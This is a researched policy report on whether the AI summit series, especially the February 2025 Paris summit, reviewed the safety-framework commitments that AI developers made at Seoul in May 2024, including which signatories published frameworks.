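# Whether AI summits reviewed the safety commitments developers made at Seoul

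## What developers promised at Seoul and what a review would check

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments") are voluntary promises by AI developers about severe risks from their most capable models. Sixteen developers made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and the host governments, the United Kingdom and South Korea, announced them. One promise was to publish a safety framework, a document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks, before the next summit, in France. Four more developers joined in February 2025. The commitments have no legal force, so whether anyone checked them depended on governments, later summits and outside groups.

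Seoul was the second summit in a series. The UK held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. Paris followed in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva is next in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). No permanent body runs the series. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) explains that each host sets its own agenda and that the main focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. A follow-up with the same title (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts still drove the agenda after New Delhi and that the secretariat was still ad hoc. A promise due at the next summit therefore passes to a host with other plans. French officials were already saying in 2024 that safety would be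 only one of five topics in Paris, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The commitments run to about two pages. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces them in full. The signatories first promise to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly and "to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework". The deadline is "the upcoming AI Summit in France". Publishing the framework is therefore both one of the promises and the proof that a signatory has kept the others. But a framework mostly describes what a company intends to do, so it is weak proof of what the company has done.

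The commitments cover only frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence. A signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue that most of the paragraphs do not yet apply to it, and the text has no procedure for settling that argument.

Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover the first outcome, that developers "effectively identify, assess and manage risks".

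Under paragraph I, signatories commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life. They firmly promise an assessment before deployment, but promise assessments before and during training only "as appropriate". Signatories should weigh what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider, "as appropriate", results from outside evaluators and their own governments.

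Paragraph II covers thresholds, the points at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the developer reduces it. Signatories promise to set thresholds, assess whether a model has crossed one, and monitor how close it is to doing so. They should take input from trusted actors, explain how they arrived at each threshold, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A closing note lets developers choose what to base thresholds on, such as capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the deployment setting, but adds a condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A framework published on time would still fail this condition if its thresholds were too vague to test.

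In Paragraph III, developers promised to explain how they would choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds. Examples include changing a system's behaviour and strong security for unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who has them run the model.

Signatories promise in paragraph IV to set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They may continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below it, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest language in the document, and the UK's press release and the newspapers led with it or gave it prominence. Its force depends on the developer's own assessment and on the thresholds the developer wrote under paragraph II, so a company with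 very high thresholds could release almost anything and still keep this promise.

In Paragraph V, signatories promise to keep investing in the work described in the earlier paragraphs and to take account of emerging best practice and international standards. Paragraph VI, the only one under the second outcome, accountability, commits them to act on what they write down under the first five. They promise to "adhere to the commitments outlined in I-V" and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for doing so.

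The third outcome is transparency to outsiders. Under paragraph VII, signatories agree to tell the public how they are implementing the preceding commitments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* singled out this exception in its report on the agreement. Each company decides for itself whether the exception applies. It should still give trusted actors the information it withholds from the public, "including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it is headquartered.

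Paragraph VIII comes closest to addressing outside checks. It commits signatories to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing the risks of the models, the adequacy of the company's safety framework, and the company's adherence to it. The drafters therefore had outside scrutiny of adherence in mind, but they asked only for an explanation of it. A signatory can keep the commitment by stating that nobody outside the company takes part.

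The text also lets signatories change their approaches as the science evolves, provided they are open about the changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". A company may therefore weaken its framework as well as strengthen it, and the text sets no timetable for the update. But anyone who keeps the old version of a framework can test whether the company met its duty to be open, by comparing that version with the new one and looking for the explanation.

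Outside the numbered paragraphs, the signatories affirm a list of current best practices but set no deadline for them. These include red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), protecting against insider threats, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do.

### Who signed

Nine of the original sixteen signatories are headquartered in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China).

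The UK government keeps the official list of signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its update log has two entries, one for the first publication on 21 May 2024 and one for the addition of further organisations on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the same day that the new signatories were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The resulting twenty names match those in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The Paris summit opened the following Monday, so the four new signatories had one weekend to meet the original deadline, if it applied to them.

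The hosts presented the range of developers' home countries as an achievement, but it complicates any check. Under paragraph VII, developers would share confidential information with as many as six home governments, which would have no obligation to pool it or apply a common standard. One of the six, China, attended in Seoul but is not on the list of countries that signed the ministers' closing statement.

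### What the text leaves open

The Seoul text sets a deadline but names no one to review what developers publish. It gives no criteria a framework must meet and no format for reporting, so twenty developers could publish documents with little in common. It also sets no consequence for missing the deadline or publishing a document with no substance. Developers are to disclose information to the public and their home governments. The text mentions the next summit only as a date.

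The companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but some of those involved expected them to present or discuss the frameworks there too. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government press release that announced the commitments, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France. Shortly before Paris, Velasco and colleagues wrote that companies had committed to "present risk management frameworks in Paris". Presenting never became an obligation, and a developer could comply fully by putting its framework on a website in January and sending nobody to France. But the paper's account is evidence that some kind of presentation was expected, because several of its writers had studied the summit series closely and the workshop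 behind it included organisers of earlier summits.

Neither of the governments' declarations from Seoul assigned anyone to examine what the sixteen signatories publish. In the leaders' declaration, published by the UK government, the participants recognise the responsibility of developers and "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a longer statement the next day, preserved in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It does not mention the commitments. The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which risks become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. They also recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier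 models. The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presents shared thresholds as the work of states and frameworks as the work of companies.

Shared thresholds would have helped a reviewer a good deal by providing an outside standard for judging the thresholds that companies wrote themselves. Without them, a reviewer has to measure each developer's framework mainly against its own wording.

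It was reasonable to leave out a reviewer. Velasco and colleagues credit the loose format of the early summits with winning political buy-in, and they warn that too much rigidity could undermine it. Fewer companies might well have signed if the commitments had named an inspector, though that is a guess; the signatories included companies in both California and Beijing. Publicity was also supposed to provide some scrutiny. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, said in the UK government's announcement that he expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". On this view, people who read the frameworks act as the reviewers, and a formal reviewer can be added later. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promises in the same release and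 said that regulation would have to accompany them.

When the Seoul commitments were announced, there was already reason to doubt that voluntary commitments were enough. At Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The magazine asked the responsible UK ministry whether voluntary commitments were still enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date. Velasco and colleagues, though they valued flexibility, recommended keeping a small core team from summit to summit and holding interim meetings for purposes including tracking progress on earlier commitments. The summit series had not adopted such a team by July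 2026. That year, the nonprofit Partnership on AI announced in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* that it would track past and future summit commitments itself.

### Four questions for every later case

The word "review" covers a lot of ground, from a line in a communiqué to an inspector reading a company's email. Four questions help to separate the cases that follow. No government or signatory ever agreed to them, and they serve here purely as a yardstick:

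1. Did anyone have a mandate to check?
2. Did the checker state criteria?
3. Did the checker examine each signatory?
4. Did the checker publish the findings?

From here on, "review" means an exercise for which the answer to all four questions is yes. A stocktake is a general account of progress on a set of promises, with no finding on each signatory, such as a summit chair's report that "most companies have now published frameworks." A mention is weaker still and records only that the commitments exist, as the leaders' declaration in Seoul did by noting them.

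Outside groups have produced a fourth kind of document, the scorecard, which grades developers by the group's own criteria. A good scorecard can earn a yes to every question except the first, which concerns the mandate. A careful volunteer can read a framework as well as an official can, but the mandate matters because of paragraph VII, in which signatories said they would share details too sensitive for the public with their home governments or a body those governments appoint. A reviewer with a government's mandate could cite that promise when asking for the material, while a volunteer has only what a company publishes or chooses to share.

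The fourth question, on publication, is the most open to challenge, because other industries accept confidential reviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which keeps the results of its plant reviews private but lets plants say that a review took place. Confidentiality can make staff more candid, but it leaves outsiders with no assurance. The Seoul commitments were promises to the public as well as to governments, so publication remains one of the criteria. A government could therefore score a no even if it had examined a signatory thoroughly in private.

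### A worked example

Suppose that a signatory publishes a framework a week before the Paris summit. Under its threshold for biological weapons, the company will treat the risk as intolerable if a model could meaningfully help an untrained person make one. The framework explains the reasoning for this threshold, describes tests before each release, and states that senior management will withhold a model that exceeds it. Three months later, the company releases a new model. A review would check whether the company has kept its Seoul promises.

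A reader can check some of the commitments online in an afternoon. A developer's published framework gives its date, the risk threshold and the reason for that threshold, and a reader can see whether it includes the examples of intolerable situations that paragraph II calls for. The framework contains little of the information needed to check the other commitments.

| Paragraph | What the published framework can show | What needs evidence of conduct |
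|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | A plan for tests before release | That the tests took place, and when |
| II. Thresholds | The thresholds, the reasoning and the examples | How close the new model came to a threshold |
| III. Safeguards | The safeguards and how the company chooses them | That they are in place and work |
| IV. Stopping | A procedure for withholding a model | That managers followed it under pressure |
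| V. Investment | A statement of intent | Budgets, staffing, changes in practice |
| VI. Adherence | Named roles and committees | That I to V happened, with enough resources |
| VII. Transparency | What the company chose to disclose | What it held back, why, and what its government received |
| VIII. Outsiders' role | The explanation itself | That outsiders really played the part described |

Paragraph VIII is the only one that a reviewer could come close to checking from the document alone, because in it companies promise to explain something. In paragraphs II, III and IV, companies promise to write something and then act on it. Anyone can verify that the text exists, but almost nobody outside a company can verify that it acts accordingly. Paragraph VI is almost entirely about conduct.

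Paragraph IV is also hard to check because it binds a company only when a model reaches a threshold. Outsiders can't distinguish a company whose model stayed safely below the threshold from one that never tested properly, since both release a model and report no breach. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to go back to paragraphs I and II and see the test results.

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence such a reviewer could use into four tiers. Structural sources show how a company means to govern itself, and include organisation charts, board minutes and everything it has made public. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether the procedures exist in practice. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and attendance at meetings, show habits that nobody wrote down. Technical sources include evaluation results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests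 of the model. For the biological threshold, a reviewer would want at least the evaluation results, the record of who approved the release and when, and a conversation with the people who ran the tests about whether they had enough time.

The reviewer must also turn the framework's prose into yes-or-no questions. Homewood and colleagues give a made-up objective, that a company's safety case (its structured argument that a model is safe enough) remains accurate after release. They break it into five controls, including a quarterly threat review and two named staff members who monitor the case. A reviewer can check whether the company has assigned those two people. Real frameworks are often hard to break down this way. Homewood and colleagues found a line in Anthropic's framework that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which the company cannot breach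 because "may" does not require it to do anything. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks and similarly concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them.

All of this concerns compliance, meaning whether a company does what its framework says. Homewood and colleagues leave adequacy, meaning whether the framework would keep the risk acceptable if followed perfectly, to a different kind of review. The Seoul text calls for some of each. Paragraph VI is about compliance, while the demand in paragraph IV to keep risks below thresholds means little unless the thresholds are sensible. The company in the example could pass every compliance test and still have set its threshold in the wrong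 place, for instance by counting only help to people without training when help to trained biologists was the greater danger.

Companies have fair grounds to be wary of this kind of access. A reviewer who sees security arrangements can leak or exploit them. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. Reviewers who depend on a large client's fees may also go easy on it, and employees may keep quiet in interviews for fear of their managers. Other industries manage these problems with logged access, supervised reading rooms and anonymous reporting channels. Where the evidence still falls short, a reviewer can report that it was impossible to determine whether the company kept a given promise, which could happen often with a framework full of "may"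 and "as appropriate".

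## The Paris summit of February 2025

### The closed conference in San Francisco

The one official checkpoint between Seoul and Paris was a conference on safety frameworks, which was closed to the public. AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, held it in the San Francisco area on 21 and 22 November 2024. The UK government had announced it two months earlier, in *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024), as a chance for companies to "take stock and share ideas and insights" before the French summit. Developers were to set out details of their frameworks, and researchers were to discuss them.

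The guest list is only partly public. A member of the public filed two freedom-of-information requests about it. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to the first, officials said they were mainly inviting signatories' employees who worked on the commitments, with specialist researchers as a second group. They withheld individuals' names as personal data. The requester then asked for organisations instead, and the department released a list of more than forty, including evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, the AI Now Institute, and public bodies such as the EU AI Office, the US AI Safety Institute and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The list covers invitations, so some of these organisations may not have attended, and neither reply shows which of the sixteen signatories sent anyone. Officials described the event as closed, with room for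 90 people.

The AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) contains the organisers' call for submissions, which indicates the agenda and follows the Seoul text closely. On thresholds (paragraph II), the organisers asked how to validate them, whether they should rest on capabilities alone, and who should set them. On safeguards and stopping (paragraphs III and IV), they asked how to judge whether protections are robust and which models need what level of security. On paragraphs VII and VIII, they asked what companies should tell the public, what they should tell only governments, and how to build up an auditing industry. They also asked what help would be wanted by companies that had yet to produce a framework.

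The organisers posed these questions to the field as open research problems, though a reviewer would ask much the same ones. They did not require any signatory to answer them about its own framework. Signatories were only "welcome to present their current or draft safety frameworks (or parts thereof)" for feedback.

The fullest account of what the companies presented is *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a January 2025 blog post by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, published by the conference's co-host, GovAI. It calls the conference "an additional checkpoint" at which companies shared detailed updates on their frameworks, but it names no company and describes no update. AISI had said it intended to publish lightly edited proceedings, including most of the submissions, but a web search found none. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which companies brought drafts, what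 other attendees thought of them, or whether any company changed a threshold afterwards.

By the four questions, this was a workshop. AISI is a government body, but its announced task was to help companies design and implement frameworks, and nobody had asked it to check compliance. None of the sixteen signatories has its headquarters in Britain, so AISI could not cite the part of paragraph VII about home governments to request confidential details. The organisers had topics but no criteria, presenting was optional, and no findings on individual companies were published.

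Holding a workshop on drafts in November made sense, provided that someone looked at the finished documents in February. The deadline was still eleven weeks away, so no company could have missed it yet, and a company will more readily show a half-finished threshold to ninety specialists than to the press.

### What people expected of Paris

GovAI wanted the Paris summit to review the Seoul commitments, and later summits to keep doing so. Dennis and colleagues proposed making the series "the definitive global forum for tracking progress on frontier AI safety commitments". Companies would update governments and other attendees on their safety frameworks, and regular public scrutiny would hold them to their commitments. The series would also recruit more signatories, especially in China, where Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance had not signed.

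Dennis and colleagues thought that securing the existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them, since asking for too much could drive participants away while a new US administration settled in. They proposed neither an examiner nor a standard for the frameworks. If France had adopted the whole plan, the result would have been a stocktake based on companies' own reports, which falls short of a review. Ben Garfinkel, one of the five writers, had hoped at the time of Seoul that the public would judge the companies, and a regular slot at the summits would have given people something to judge them on.

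French officials appeared to support a review of companies' safety commitments, at least in writing. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* lists five tracks for the summit: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Its section on trust describes the summit as an opportunity to "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by the leading AI companies. This is the closest thing to an official promise of follow-up, but it does not mention Seoul or specify who would conduct the review, which companies it would cover, or what form it would take.

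Elsewhere in the same document, the officials diagnosed the problem fairly well. They complained that the accountability of AI companies was very strict in the commitments demanded of them but very loose in practice, because of "the lack of competent control institutions". They proposed designing a better system of global governance with everyone taking part, but did not propose starting with the commitments due that week.

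Guillaume Poupard led the track on trust as the French president's envoy. According to the French Presidency, it brought together more than 20 states, the European Commission, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. Australia took part, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported after the summit that the track had focused on improving what Bletchley and Seoul had set up. The department listed the network of AI safety institutes, the international scientific report and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The preparatory work therefore covered the Seoul commitments, although the department did not explain what "improving" them involved.

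In *Is the all-action Paris AI summit more about France*, a comment piece for MLex published on the opening morning, Hersey (2025) told readers to expect "important updates" to the Seoul commitments. Hersey also reported complaints that safety rarely appeared in the schedule.

French policy before the summit gave reason to expect less attention to the Seoul commitments. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had written the previous July that France was resisting the American and British emphasis on frontier risks, despite signing the Bletchley declaration, and had nearly blocked the EU's AI Act while trying to weaken the rules for powerful models. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* page listed three major objectives: wide access to reliable AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. Five days before the summit, members of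 the French parliament asked Anne Bouverot, the special envoy in charge of it, what she hoped it would conclude. According to the record of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), she answered that the summit's purpose was too broad to sum up in a single point, then said the goal was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

### At the Grand Palais and in the hotels

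The official week ran from 6 to 11 February. It opened with two days of scientific events at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, followed by a weekend of cultural events. On Monday 10 February, more than a thousand guests gathered at the Grand Palais for talks and round tables. On Tuesday, heads of state and government met there in a plenary session, while businesses and investors met at Station F, a start-up campus.

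One session dealt with the Seoul commitments. From ten to eleven on the Monday morning, a panel discussed what voluntary commitments had achieved so far and the difficulty of turning them into "genuine accountability", according to interface's *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). The panel divided the hour between the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process, a separate set of promises that the G7 had drawn up for AI developers. The panellists were Lisa Soder, a researcher at the think tank interface; a Japanese vice-minister; a computer scientist from the University of York; the head of the AI company AMD Silo AI; and Sara Hooker, vice-president of research at Cohere, the only one of the sixteen original signatories with a speaker.

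That session partly contradicts the best-known criticism of the programme. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that the programme "excluded follow-up from companies" that had promised frameworks in time for Paris. Campos led SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades those frameworks, so he knew the subject well and had a professional interest in its getting attention. Their claim is wrong if follow-up means any discussion at all, but it seems right if follow-up means companies reporting on what they had done, because two other witnesses agree.

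Laura Caroli, then a senior fellow at CSIS, wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that many of the companies had complied with their Seoul commitments but that none presented its framework at the event. They used the stage to talk about innovation and show off new products. The word "complied" is generous. She can only have meant that the companies had published something, because nobody could have known by mid-February whether they were following it. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted twelve companies with published frameworks.

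The other witness, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that some of the participants had given the missing presentations on their frameworks at their own sessions, arranged at short notice in hotels across the city, away from the main venue. He counts himself among the safety researchers whom the summit disappointed, and his tone shows it, but his account fits with Caroli's. The companies did explain their frameworks in Paris that week, to the people who attended the hotel sessions.

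Frameworks also came up at official side events. On 7 February, the OECD and AISI held a two-hour session on thresholds at the science conference. According to the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), a Google DeepMind researcher and a Meta policy manager spoke about the practical side of setting them, and Agnes Delaborde, chair of the trust track's safety working group, gave an introduction. The first panel was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?" The ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals for shared thresholds by the summit, but three days before it began, experts were still debating whether thresholds were a good idea.

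Four days later, SaferAI, the OECD and others ran further sessions on risk management, according to the OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, planned a public discussion the same morning on how to align the various approaches. ENS's *Securing the Future of AI* (2025), the listing for that discussion, says there was little consensus on how to structure or implement risk management frameworks. Anyone reviewing the Seoul commitments in February 2025 would therefore have had little consensus to work from.

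The deadline did have an effect. According to the University of York's *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, many leading developers published or updated their frameworks around the time of the summit. The same piece cites the computer scientist Wendy Hall's remark that trust comes from keeping commitments, and adds that nobody had yet seen how the companies would keep theirs. A summit date can evidently push companies to publish even when the host does not plan to review the results. This kind of pressure takes little effort to apply, but it works only once per deadline, and the Seoul text sets only one deadline.

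### What came out of it

The promised stocktake is hard to find among the summit's results. The trade body techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists four main developments: the international scientific report on AI safety, a $400 million foundation for public interest AI called Current AI, an environmental coalition of 91 partners, and the final statement. It includes Reid Hoffman, who had once looked forward to discussing Inflection AI's framework in France, among the foundation's supporters.

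The French government's account is similar. On 18 March 2025 the minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, reported to parliament on the summit, which she called an immense success. Her opening statement, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), covers the final declaration, the foundation, the environmental coalition and €109 billion in private investment, but does not mention the Seoul commitments. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, reported a *point d'étape*, or progress review, during the summit, but this was a meeting with partner agencies about their own initiatives and shared priorities.

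Six web searches, three in French and three in English, turned up no review by the French government or the trust track of developers' commitments. The searches did not cover news archives. The working group may also have reviewed each framework privately without publishing its notes, in which case neither the public nor most of the governments at the summit could use them.

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the summit's final statement and listed 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. In the paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commend the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul and add, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The next sentence is about information integrity and transparency. The French version, on the Gendarmerie nationale's website, has "made" instead of "launched". Neither wording indicates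 whether anyone had kept the commitments.

The Paris statement "noted" the Seoul commitments. A commentary published by eTrade for all, a development partnership under the UN's trade body, placed that wording just short of ignoring the commitments and far from endorsing them, even though the commentary defends the summit. This is a fair reading of diplomatic language, but it is weaker evidence of a retreat than it seems, because the leaders in Seoul had used the same verb. They did so on the day the companies made the commitments, when there was nothing else to report. By the Paris summit nine months later, the deadline had arrived, and some companies had published their frameworks while others had not. The governments could have welcomed the frameworks, regretted the gaps, or said how many companies had published. Instead, they repeated the Seoul wording and did not mention the deadline.

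In their closing paragraph, the governments looked forward to a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the UN's AI for Good summit as occasions "to follow up on our commitments". These were the governments' own commitments, and no company had promised to report to any of those meetings.

China signed the Paris statement, which noted the Seoul commitments, though it had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also signed. The United States, where nine of the original sixteen developers are based, was the only home government of those developers not to sign. Britain, which had done most to obtain the commitments and had announced them with South Korea, also refused. A British spokesperson, whom CSIS quotes from the Financial Times, said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance"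 and did not do enough on harder questions of national security.

For the Paris summit, none of the four questions can be answered with a clear yes. The closest thing to a mandate was the press kit's promise to take stock, but French officials named nobody to carry it out and stated no criteria. No session went through the signatories in turn, and no findings appeared. In public, the summit produced only a mention of the commitments and an hour's discussion of progress in general.

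### Why nobody examined the signatories

The organisers gave no reason on the public record for dropping the stocktake, and they may not have seen themselves as dropping it. They did make a serious case for the summit as a whole. Chappaz told the Assemblée nationale that France wanted a very broad meeting, open to countries everywhere and not only to those that build well-known models, because a technology with such effects could not be left to a few big companies. According to the French Presidency's press kit, only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. A series that began with 28 invited countries and the EU had a legitimacy problem, and Paris partly solved it.

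Others defended the change of subject on its merits. The commentary at eTrade for all called the summit a success that turned attention from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good. A report for AI for Good, the UN telecommunication agency's platform, described the French approach to safety as pragmatic, looking "to tools not rules". In the trust track, French officials similarly wanted open technical solutions and common standards that anyone could use, which might do more for the safety of ordinary systems than another set of corporate documents.

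These are good arguments for a broad summit, but weaker ones against checking the Seoul commitments, which would have taken little away from the rest of the agenda. The summit covered energy, copyright, disinformation and labour markets. In a day or two, and without a vote, an official could have compiled a two-page table of the sixteen companies, with a link to each framework or a blank where one was missing. Holding large companies to their written promises would also have been a natural place to begin if the worry was that a few of them had too much say over the technology.

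The size of the meeting only partly explains the lack of a review. CSIS notes that Bletchley Park was capped at 100 people from 30 countries, whereas Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made consensus far harder. This surely helps explain the thin final statement. Most of the governments present had no frontier developer at home and little reason to spend time negotiating about one. But a host can publish a stocktake in its own name, and Britain and South Korea had announced the commitments without asking 100 countries to agree on the wording.

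France's interest in investment explains more. In a speech at the Grand Palais, published by the government information site Vie publique, President Macron thanked the audience for €109 billion in private French and foreign investment. Before the opening, his advisers told reporters that they expected the summit to bring in more. Hersey's report quotes one of them, Claire Vernet-Garnier, as saying "we're not theorizing about AI, we're showing that AI is here". The French press kit promoted nine of the original sixteen signatories. It boasted of the research and decision-making centres that Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung had in France, of Amazon's investments there, and of Mistral as a national champion. Reviewing the commitments would have been awkward for France, because an honest table would have shown blanks for some of these companies, possibly including Mistral,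 on the day it hoped to celebrate them.

This evidence is circumstantial, though it does show that the host had little to gain from the stocktake and something to lose. No document shows that an official removed the stocktake to protect an investor, and governments do regulate companies that they also court.

The explanation that got the most attention at the time was American policy. Vice President JD Vance told the leaders, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted on a statement without references to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text fits that report poorly. It does not mention existential risk, but it refers to the UN General Assembly and to an international discussion on AI and the environment, and the United States did not sign it.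 The reported conditions also did not mention voluntary commitments by companies.

The timing also counts against the American explanation. France had chosen the summit's five topics, with safety as part of one, while Joe Biden was still president, and Carnegie's analysts had described French resistance to the frontier-risk agenda four months before the US election. A more sympathetic US administration might have asked France about the stocktake. The new one had no wish to, and Britain was unhappy and did not sign the final text, so no influential government was left to insist on a review. The change in the US position probably reduced the pressure on France to hold one, rather than creating pressure to drop it.

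The AI summits also lacked a permanent secretariat. A French team prepared the Paris summit and set up a secretariat for it, with a steering committee of about 40 countries and international institutions that met five times. None of these bodies had inherited an instruction to report on the Seoul commitments. In most treaty systems, a secretariat circulates a list before each meeting of who has reported and who has not, whatever the host's priorities, and embarrassment pushes those who have not reported to do so. The AI summits had no one in that role. This made the stocktake optional, but France still had the means to do it, with a trust envoy, a safety working group with a chair, and around 30 companies in the same track. Officials had also put the intention in writing.

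The most likely explanation is that France decided well before February to hold a different kind of summit, that its hopes for investment gave it no reason to revisit the companies' promises, and that the structure of the summit series did not require it to. A full review in February would have been impractical anyway, because some of the frameworks and four of the signatures were only days old. But the leaders could have commissioned a review that week and asked for the results in New Delhi, and the final statement contains no such request.

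Several participants were pessimistic after the summit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called it a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end so that governments could focus on the UN and other existing bodies. Those bodies had no record of the companies' performance either. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, used a civil society group's tracker when it discussed the February deadline.

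## Which signatories published a framework, and the Midas Project's grades

If xAI's draft counts, ten of the original sixteen signatories had a safety framework online by 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. By the end of that year, twelve of the twenty signatories had one. These numbers come from the companies' own documents and two outside sources, METR's index of the frameworks and the grades given to the companies by the Midas Project, a US watchdog nonprofit.

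### When each framework appeared

An asterisk marks the four companies that signed in February 2025.

| Signatory | First framework | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| **Before Seoul** | | |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.3 in May 2026; version 3.4 undated |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2 by December 2025 |
| Google | May 2024 | Version 3.0 by December 2025 |
| **Between Seoul and 10 February 2025** | | |
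| Naver | June 2024 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Magic* | July 2024 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon | February 2025 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | Final version August 2025; new versions December 2025 and June 2026 |
| **Date uncertain** | | |
| Nvidia* | By March 2025 | On METR's list, December 2025 |
| **A related document only** | | |
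| IBM | Summary of its AI governance, by March 2025 | No framework for severe risks, late 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | Framework for on-device AI, by March 2025 | Not on METR's main list, late 2025 |
| **None found** | | |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax*, 01.AI* | None | None, late 2025 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks, the main thing they promised at Seoul, before they made the promise. Google had done so only four days earlier. Anthropic rewrote its framework in October 2024, and Google updated its own just before the Paris summit. OpenAI still had its 2023 framework, labelled a beta version, at the deadline, and METR linked to that version in March 2025. The Seoul text allows this because it sets a deadline for publishing a framework but does not require a new one.

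The promise probably made more difference to the other seven companies among the original sixteen that published on time. Naver published its framework within weeks of Seoul, and the other six waited until February 2025. Some might have written a framework anyway, but six appearing in such a short time is hard to explain without the deadline.

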